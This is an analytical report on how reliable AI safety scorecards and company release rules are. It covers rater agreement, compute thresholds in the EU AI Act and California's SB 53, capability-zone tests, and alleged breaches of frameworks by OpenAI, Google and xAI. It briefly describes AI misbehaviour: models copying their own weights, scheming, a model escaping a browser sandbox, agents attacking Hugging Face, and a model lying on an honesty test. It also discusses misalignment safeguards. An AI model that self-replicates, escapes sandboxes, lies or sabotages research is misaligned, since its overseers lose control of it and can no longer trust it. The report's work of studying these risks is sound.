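A small example shows how much this choice matters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 technical controls on the use of AI models, from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). An engineer who had not seen those ratings then rated seven of the controls. The two raters agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. The published results are consistent with both raters giving a 1 to three controls, a 2 to one and a 3 to one, and with Ansari giving a 1 to the other two where the engineer gave a 2.

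Two of the seven pairs of ratings differ, each by one step, so the observed disagreement with quadratic weights is 2/7, or 0.286. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference when each of Ansari's seven ratings is paired with each of the engineer's seven, which is 54/49, or 1.102. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.286/1.102 = 0.74. Linear weights give 0.63 and no weights give 0.53, so the same ratings count as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement depending on the formula. Ansari chose quadratic weights before comparing the ratings, published all three figures, and warned that changing a single rating would move the result by about 0.13.

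### Scorecards that report no agreement figure

In SaferAI's procedure, one researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until, as Stelling and colleagues put it, "disagreements were minimal". This produced no independent second score to compare with the first. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could differ over the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%).

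This division of labour also weakens their finding that the peer ceiling was by far the highest in governance, because governance had a different first scorer. If that person scored more generously, that explains part of the gap. The reviewers checked that scores were consistent across companies, but that check could miss a difference in strictness between dimensions.

Agreement after discussion is a poor guide to how closely raters agreed before it. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three AI models graded students' spoken exams, deliberated and graded again. In the first group of students, the share of scores on which all three agreed exactly rose from 29% to 74%. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters, rose from 0.52 to 0.86. The discussion may well have improved the grades, since the most lenient model changed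 its scores the most. But a reader who saw only the 0.86 would greatly overestimate how well three graders working separately would agree.

For this reason, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) advises evaluators to calculate agreement before discussing their differences, to state in advance whether they will use linear or quadratic weights, and to keep the original scores, which show where a rubric needs rewriting. SaferAI's scores could still be tested this way if an outsider scored a random sample of the criteria from the frameworks alone before looking at the published scores.

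The Future of Life Institute collected independent judgements but publishes only their average, not their spread. Not every expert graded every domain, so at least some of the averages rest on fewer than seven grades. If seven grades in a domain had a standard deviation of one letter grade, or one point, their average would have a standard error of 1/√7, or about 0.38 points. Averaging six domains would reduce this to about 0.15 if each expert's errors were unrelated across domains, but would not reduce it at all if an expert who was too hard on a company in one domain was equally hard on it in all six. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 points over Google DeepMind could therefore be a real difference or noise. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 points over Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful in either case.

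The Institute could publish an agreement figure for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) had a mixed panel score commercial AI products from 1 to 10, but it could not report any measure of reliability because nobody had kept the individual scores.

### How much averaging helps

For grades and percentages, researchers usually measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being scored:

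ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining error)

Here an item would be a company or a launch. The ICC is 1 if the raters agree on every launch's score and the scores differ between launches, and 0 if the scores depend entirely on who is rating.

Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters when one rater alone has reliability *r*:

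reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Two recent clinical studies of AI advice give realistic values of *r*. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a single clinician's ratings of answers to diabetes questions had a reliability of 0.272. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found 0.269 for psychiatrists. An ICC below 0.40 is usually considered poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised the reliability to about 0.53 in both studies, which matches the formula.

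With seven raters, a reliability of 0.27 rises to 7 × 0.27 / (1 + 6 × 0.27) = 0.72, which counts as good. With four it would be 0.60, and with the 20 or so that Alaga and colleagues recommend for a survey it would be 0.88. A panel can therefore produce a fairly stable grade even if each member is unreliable. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute knows whether its experts are more or less consistent than these clinicians.

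The formula assumes that each rater's errors are independent of the others'. A shared bias breaks this assumption, and readers cannot detect it from the reliability figure. If all seven experts give a company with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt, the formula counts the extra credit as a real difference between companies, and measured reliability goes up.

### When experts disagree about values

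Averaging also fails when raters want different things, and the study by Jafari and colleagues is the clearest recent evidence. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI-generated replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as the severity of potential harm and the quality of listening. They had detailed descriptions of every score, had practised together for 90 minutes, and did not know which model wrote each reply. Single-rater reliability was still low, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295.

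The lowest figure was for whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C said that a high score required the reply to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

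Each psychiatrist applied a clear standard consistently, so neither made random errors that an average could cancel. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither would defend. A larger panel would give a steadier average, but how high it was would depend on how many people like Rater A and how many like Rater C the organisers invited.

The psychiatrists disagreed most where the stakes were high, on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The study shows that psychiatrists can disagree in this way even with training and a detailed rubric. It cannot show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists in general, because it had only three raters, whom Jafari and colleagues chose partly for their different approaches.

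Reviewers are likely to have similar disputes over AI launches. One may think a company must show its model is safe before release, while another may think critics must show it is dangerous. The raters of the fictional Larkfield model disagreed in this way.

### What a written rubric can change

The rubric in the psychiatrists' study didn't specify whether a reply had to state that it came from an AI, which was part of the problem. A sentence settling this would probably have brought Raters A and C's scores much closer. They might still have disagreed about whether the rule was right, but that dispute would have taken place among the people writing the rubric, where others could see it and argue about it.

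*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between AI models with and without a written rubric. The models graded how serious it would be for a doctor's notes to omit particular facts from a consultation, rating each omission as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models grading without a rubric had a kappa of 0.177, barely better than chance. Two models using one reached 0.662.

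The increase cannot all be attributed to the rubric, because the first pair of graders were successive versions of one company's model and graded 171 items, while the second pair came from different companies and graded 683. Still, the confidence intervals are far apart, and results from human graders offer some support. Two clinicians who applied the same rubric to separate sets of findings matched the existing grades exactly on 25 of 32 and were never more than one grade away.

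The rubric also made both models grade more severely than they did without it. In a rubric for past launches, the wording that makes raters consistent could likewise make all of them stricter or more lenient. Their agreement alone would not show whether the new level of strictness was right.

Rubrics seem to help most when they direct raters to something visible in the text. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) had four AI models score Japanese companies' reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Average weighted kappa was 0.65 on whether a report followed recognised outside standards, which a reader can largely settle by looking for the standards' names. It was 0.36 on how specific the company's targets were and 0.30 on whether the company had adequate means of tracking progress. Raters of safety frameworks should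 likewise find it easy to agree on whether a framework names a threshold for biological weapons, and much harder to agree on whether the safeguards attached to that threshold are sufficient.

### When scorecards rank companies differently

Another way to look for agreement is to compare scorecards from different groups that graded the same companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

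SaferAI's study and the Summer 2026 Index have five companies in common and rank them in nearly the same order. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, and they differ only in which company is third and which is fourth. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders would match the Index at least that well, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

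The two scorecards are not independent, however, because the Institute's experts drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they graded safety frameworks. If SaferAI overlooked a passage, the experts may never have seen it. Companies that publish a lot also tend to do well on both scorecards, whatever their models are like.

The Transparency Index, compiled separately, agrees less closely with SaferAI. It places Google above OpenAI and both above Meta, which gives a correlation of 0.9 with the Future of Life Institute but only 0.7 with SaferAI. Its results for other companies differ more sharply. The index puts DeepSeek in the same middle group as OpenAI and Meta, while the Institute gives it an F. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, 95 out of 100, but satisfied only 53% of the White House indicators. An index of openness need not match a scorecard of safety practices, so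 these conflicts do not show that either is wrong.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Several agencies sell ratings of companies' ESG performance, and their ratings of the same company often conflict. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies and found that the correlation between any two ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories, which allowed them to divide the disagreement into three parts:

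- **Scope:** the agencies count different things. One includes lobbying, for example, and another leaves it out.
- **Measurement:** they assess the same thing differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- **Weight:** they disagree about how much each thing matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An agency's overall opinion of a company also seemed to influence its scores in particular categories, a form of the halo effect. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since its experts know which company they are grading and Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. Anthropic may simply be better in all five. A first test would be to check whether each expert's grades move together across domains that have little to do with each other, but that requires the individual grades.

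Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind to differences in scope. Meta's framework was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while other scorecards also counted safety research and system cards. But the Institute's experts also put Google DeepMind slightly ahead in the safety frameworks domain, where the scope was nearly the same as SaferAI's.

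Different weights alone could explain that. Meta scored higher on three of SaferAI's four equally weighted dimensions, but Google DeepMind led by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. Google DeepMind would move ahead if risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total instead of 25% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. The Institute's experts were free to use such weights. Both companies also revised their frameworks between the two assessments, which could also explain the difference.

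A test on past launches can have all the raters apply the same version of one framework, with the same weights, to the same fixed set of documents. The raters then cannot differ over scope, weight or timing. They can still differ over measurement, which caused more than half of the disagreement in the ESG ratings.

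## What happens when a release rule is re-run on models already released?

Nobody seems to have published a re-run of a company's whole framework across a series of past launches. The partial re-runs that exist apply either a legal limit on training compute or a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Two people applying a compute limit will nearly always reach the same verdict, but that verdict is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Capability thresholds track danger more closely, but their verdicts depend much more on who applies them and when.

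### Two limits on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets one at 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which companies have to do safety work and report on it, but they don't block releases.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

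Under California's law, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) explains in *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* that every frontier developer has transparency and whistleblower duties, but only large ones must meet the safety and risk analysis requirements. Another firm, Davis Polk, notes in *California governor signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* that the operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run.

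### Running the limits on known models

Companies seldom publish a model's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it when they know the model's size and how much text the developer used:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters.

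Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its total comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

The model below the compute limit is the more capable of the two. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes general test results for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, DeepSeek scored 69.7% and Llama 54.4%. On a 2024 mathematics contest, DeepSeek scored 53.3% and Llama 30.0%. Llama was slightly better at following instructions. None of these tests measures danger, but they show that a compute limit can pick out the weaker model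 when a competitor has found more efficient methods.

Later stages of training further weaken the link between compute and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss is a different quantity from compute, and California's count of operations does include reinforcement learning, but such a count cannot measure how much capability a developer got from those operations.

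### Frontier models below California's line

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. An earlier sign came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a note in which its writer said Anthropic had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model.

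A rule based only on each model's compute would therefore have missed some, though not necessarily all, of the most capable models of 2026. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, guesses that several of Anthropic's Opus models fall below the threshold, and he points out that the disclosure is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above it.

Anthropic is still subject to SB 53, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic already publishes a compliance framework for the law. A large frontier developer must keep its framework up to date and protect whistleblowers even if its latest release used very little compute.

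Other duties apply only to a "frontier model". A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new one and report a critical safety incident involving one within 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A Claude model below the compute threshold triggers neither duty. The law also defines catastrophic risk only in terms of a frontier model's contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk in this legal sense, regardless of its capabilities.

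Legislators chose this limit. A California State Assembly analysis lists excluding models below the compute threshold as one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

Kaplan's disclosure is not evidence that the models below California's threshold were dangerous or that Anthropic released them carelessly. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models regardless of their compute, but California relies on the company to do so voluntarily for models below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold covers any of these models that took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a Claude model would have to use less than a tenth of California's threshold to fall below both.

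A fixed compute threshold also covers fewer models of a given capability as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that recent improvements roughly triple what a developer gets from the same compute. If he is right, a developer could now use 10²⁶ operations to match a model that previously took 3 × 10²⁶, and only the older model would be clearly above the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must reassess the law's definitions every year. State recommendations from November 2026 propose baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

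### Sorting released models into zones

Shanghai AI Lab has applied a capability rule to more models than anyone else discussed here. Its framework, written with the safety organisation Concordia AI, sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. These lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can deploy a green model routinely while monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and for a red model the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

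The framework's users set its thresholds by working out who could cause harm, in what setting, and which abilities they would need from the model. They then test for those abilities. In the cyber tests, for example, a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the self-replication test, it has to copy its own weights and software to another machine and get the copy running without human help.

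In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab reported results for 18 models that were already available, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and none reached the red zone.

| Area of risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
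| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

Since no model crossed the red line, the exercise provides little information about whether the line is in the right place. The result would be the same whether all 18 models were well short of intolerable risk or the line was far too high.

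The framework calls for controlled deployment of models rated yellow, but developers who have already released a model's weights have given up that control. Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights, meaning anyone could download and run them. If the persuasion tests covered all 18, then "most" means at least ten were rated yellow, and at least five of those must be open-weight models.

The biological and chemical result depends on how a rater treats doubt. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said a stronger claim would need more detailed study. OpenAI treated the same kind of doubt about GPT-6 Astra as a reason to tighten its controls. Two raters who agree on the test results could still place these models in different zones if they disagree about the burden of proof.

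The second edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also made several tests harder, for example by adding 17 complex scenarios to the main test of autonomous cyberattacks, for a total of 32 environments. They found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones.

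The two lists share no models, which makes trends hard to measure. If a cyber score rises or falls between the editions, the cause could be the models or the tests. Running two or three of the 2025 models through the 2026 tests would help separate these causes.

Such verdicts also go out of date quickly. In tests by Liu and colleagues that ended in January 2026, models consistently failed hacking challenges that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering. By September, Astra was breaking out of a hardened browser's sandbox.

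### Two thresholds applied to four models

How dangerous a model is depends on what knowledge it contains and whether someone who means harm can get that knowledge out of it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit FAR.AI argue that companies should test both. They complain that most companies report only one. To show how a rule that uses both tests might work, they applied it to four models from 2024.

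They measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied. Their rule set thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
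| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | Appears safe if OpenAI controls access and secures the weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | May be safe even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | May be safe even with broader access |

Testing only the models' knowledge would have put GPT-4o and o1 in the same group, although GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests at least three times as often as o1 did.

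Bowen and colleagues say that their thresholds are arbitrary, but some classifications depend on the exact numbers more than others. GPT-4o exceeds both thresholds as long as the accuracy threshold is below 70% and the compliance threshold is below 50%, so its classification is fairly robust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is more fragile, because an accuracy threshold of 50% would move it into the group that needs controlled access, along with o1.

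A larger weakness of the exercise is that its tests are a poor guide to real harm. Answering questions about dangerous chemistry is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, and a model that complies with a request may give useless instructions. The researchers also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they could only estimate what an attacker would get after removing the safeguards.

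### One release, step by step

GPT-4o is a useful case because OpenAI had a framework when it launched the model and later replaced that framework. The question is whether OpenAI's own rule would have allowed the release.

A rater first has to choose which version of the framework to apply. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a trial version from December 2023 was in force. That version covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and rated each from Low to Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version drops persuasion and has only the High and Critical levels. Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium, so a rater using the 2025 version would not consider that risk.

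The next choice is what evidence to admit. On launch day, the public had only OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any category. The system card, which contained the test results behind that statement, came out in August, and Bowen and colleagues published their chemistry results in 2025. Freezing the evidence at launch would leave the rater with only OpenAI's statement and nothing to check it against. Moving the freeze to August would admit the system card but exclude the chemistry results.

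Identifying the model also takes some care, because OpenAI released several dated versions under the name GPT-4o. Shanghai AI Lab tested the November 2024 version, so the lab's results may not hold for the one people were using in May 2024.

The rater then has to interpret the threshold. In the 2023 version, a model reached High for weapons if it gave meaningfully better help that would let someone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological threat. OpenAI's published tests in this category covered biological threats, for which it gave a Low rating. If the rater accepts the chemistry results as evidence, they have to decide whether 70–75% on a question set and 50% compliance amount to "meaningful" help for a beginner. These figures are a reason to investigate further, but neither measures whether a beginner could make a weapon.

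With the August evidence, a rater would probably approve the release under either version of OpenAI's framework. With only the launch-day evidence, a rater who trusts the company would approve it, but one who expects the company to prove its case would hold it. A rater using the FAR.AI rule would call for added safeguards before release. Each of these raters could be applying their chosen rule correctly.

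Fixing the version and the documents in advance would remove some of these differences. The organisers of a larger test would also have to specify the exact model and what to do when evidence is missing. The meaning of "meaningful" is harder to settle, because an organiser who replaces the word with a number is testing a new rule instead of OpenAI's.

### When a company rewrites the rule

Rewriting a framework can change a verdict even more directly. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that included cyber thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July and the final framework in August. Stelling and colleagues observed that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds and that the final version no longer contained them.

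A rater using xAI's draft framework would find that Grok 4 had exceeded a limit that the final version doesn't contain. xAI could reasonably object that a draft isn't a commitment, but a rater has no other xAI framework from before the model's release to use.

The sequence of events looks bad for xAI. The company may have removed the threshold because its model had crossed it, or because it decided the underlying tests were too easy to indicate real danger, and the dates alone can't show which. SB 53 should make future cases somewhat clearer. According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), a large frontier developer must now publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, though the company writes that justification itself.

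Developers rewrite their release rules often enough to affect almost any comparison between launches. Anthropic has revised its policy about every four months on average, so two of its models launched a year apart would typically have three revisions between them. If the earlier model passes and the later one fails, the later model may be more dangerous, or the rule may have become stricter.

Applying both versions of the rule to both models can separate the effect of changing the rule from the effect of changing the model. If an old model passes the old rule but fails the new one on the same evidence, the rule must have become stricter. This only works if both versions have a threshold for the same risk, and xAI's final framework lacks one.

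### When the old model is gone, or has improved

Raters can reread an old system card, but they can't always run new tests on an old model. Anthropic and Google withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their own developer services in 2025, so outsiders can no longer easily repeat half of the FAR.AI exercise. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could repeat such tests itself or give an outside evaluator access. Open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 remain available to everyone and are the easiest to re-test, so a study of past releases may over-represent them.

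Even when a model's weights are still available, its measured ability depends on how testers use it. In its general tests, Shanghai AI Lab ran some models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. With this mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 30% to 60% on the 30 problems of the 2024 mathematics contest and from 63.2% to 87.1% on a coding test. A threshold of 50% on the contest or 75% on the coding test would have produced opposite verdicts on the same model, depending on the mode.

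The effect varies by task. With thinking switched on, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B rose from 33.3% to 76.7% on the contest but fell from 33.9% to 26.1% on GAIA, a test of using tools to answer practical questions. Testers therefore have to try several methods on each kind of task to find a model's full ability.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched with its thinking mode, so a careful tester could have used it then. Other improvements come after release, as people find better prompts and build software that lets a model browse the web, run code or check its own work. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase on the relevant benchmark, and some to more than twentyfold. On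 a task where a technique is equivalent to a twentyfold increase, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, which is twice California's threshold.

An evidence freeze does not solve this problem, because it limits which documents raters may read, not which methods testers may use on an old model. Using only the methods known at launch is the fair way to judge the company's decision, provided the company used them competently. Anthropic found in 2024 that it had not always done so. Testers can use current methods to judge whether the model has turned out to be safe to have in circulation. For an open-weight model, the answer can change for as long as people keep copies, since anyone with a copy can combine the old weights with new tools.

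## Did companies follow their own frameworks when they released earlier models?

Anthropic has admitted small breaches of its framework, and critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of larger breaches of theirs. The accused companies have answered each accusation, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the accusations.

Many of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's case against several launches. This account by the accuser is the only source for Google's and xAI's replies about the launches below.

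### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule out that it was High.

OpenAI's framework in force, from April 2025, requires a model with a High cyber rating to have, among other things, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside OpenAI. These safeguards address harm that a model causes on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time. It wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework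 calls for.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed.

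The framework can be read either way, but the critics' reading is better supported. The relevant table lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. The risk column describes the danger of a misaligned model as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the connection after the launch. But the safeguards column contains no such condition. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the arguments that a safeguards report can include, which suggests that a lack of autonomy was a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to skip it.

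OpenAI's reading also depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which is hard to establish. The company acknowledges that it has no robust test for it. In the same system card, it reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't show that the model could carry out an attack without direction, but it is a reason to want better evidence than indirect tests.

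California's attorney general enforces SB 53. The office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Three launches without risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four areas (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

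OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentions a tier. The Midas Project counts this as three violations of the law.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. This answers only part of the complaint, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI tested whether Astra would take unauthorised actions but did not publish a tier based on the results.

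OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If it promised only to assign them, their absence from the cards doesn't prove that it broke the promise. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment each time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. That duty applies only to models above the law's compute threshold, and a summary might satisfy it without naming a tier. A regulator could settle much of this by asking OpenAI for its dated tier assignments.

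California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit concerned testing rather than a release. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

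### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework commits the company to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

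When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

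Google's first answer doesn't address its promise, which depends on how much performance improved, not on whether the underlying model is new. Its second answer, that it did evaluate the model, could be a complete defence if true, because that is what the quoted promise requires.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The 31.1% score is for ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the difference probably comes from Deep Think's extra reasoning rather than the update. A fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. ARC-AGI-2 does not measure dangerous abilities, although a large jump in general reasoning is a good reason to test for them again.

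### xAI's limit on lying

xAI made the most precise promise in any of these disputes. In its August 2025 framework, it said it would not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. But the threshold is meant to limit loss of control, and Gallagher argues that this risk may be greater for a model that acts on a computer than for one that only chats. An exception for coding models would be reasonable if the only worry were users believing false statements. Gallagher mentions no such exception in the rule itself. If there is none, this is the clearest breach among the disputed cases.

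xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a dishonesty rate of 49% would be just below the limit, as the article says it is.) On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be above the limit. It still passes, because the rule is about the score.

Anyone can check the facts about Grok 4's missing model card, but it is unclear whether xAI's draft framework required the company to share its test results.

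### What makes a breach decidable

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, a minor breach and the only one that nobody disputes. Anthropic could identify it just by comparing the deadline with the date it finished. The public learned of the breach because Anthropic reported it.

An outsider can decide whether a company broke a promise only if the wording has one reasonable meaning, a defined event makes the promise apply, and there is a dated record of what the company did. xAI's rule includes a clear number, and the score has been published, but the two sides disagree about which models the rule covers. Google's promise applies after a "material" increase, which could mean five points on a benchmark or fifty, and only Google has the record of which model was running on 12 February.

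Who decides whether the event has happened also matters. In OpenAI's framework, the company's own Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. A strict rule gives a company a strong motive to find that the rule doesn't apply. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding those abilities could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

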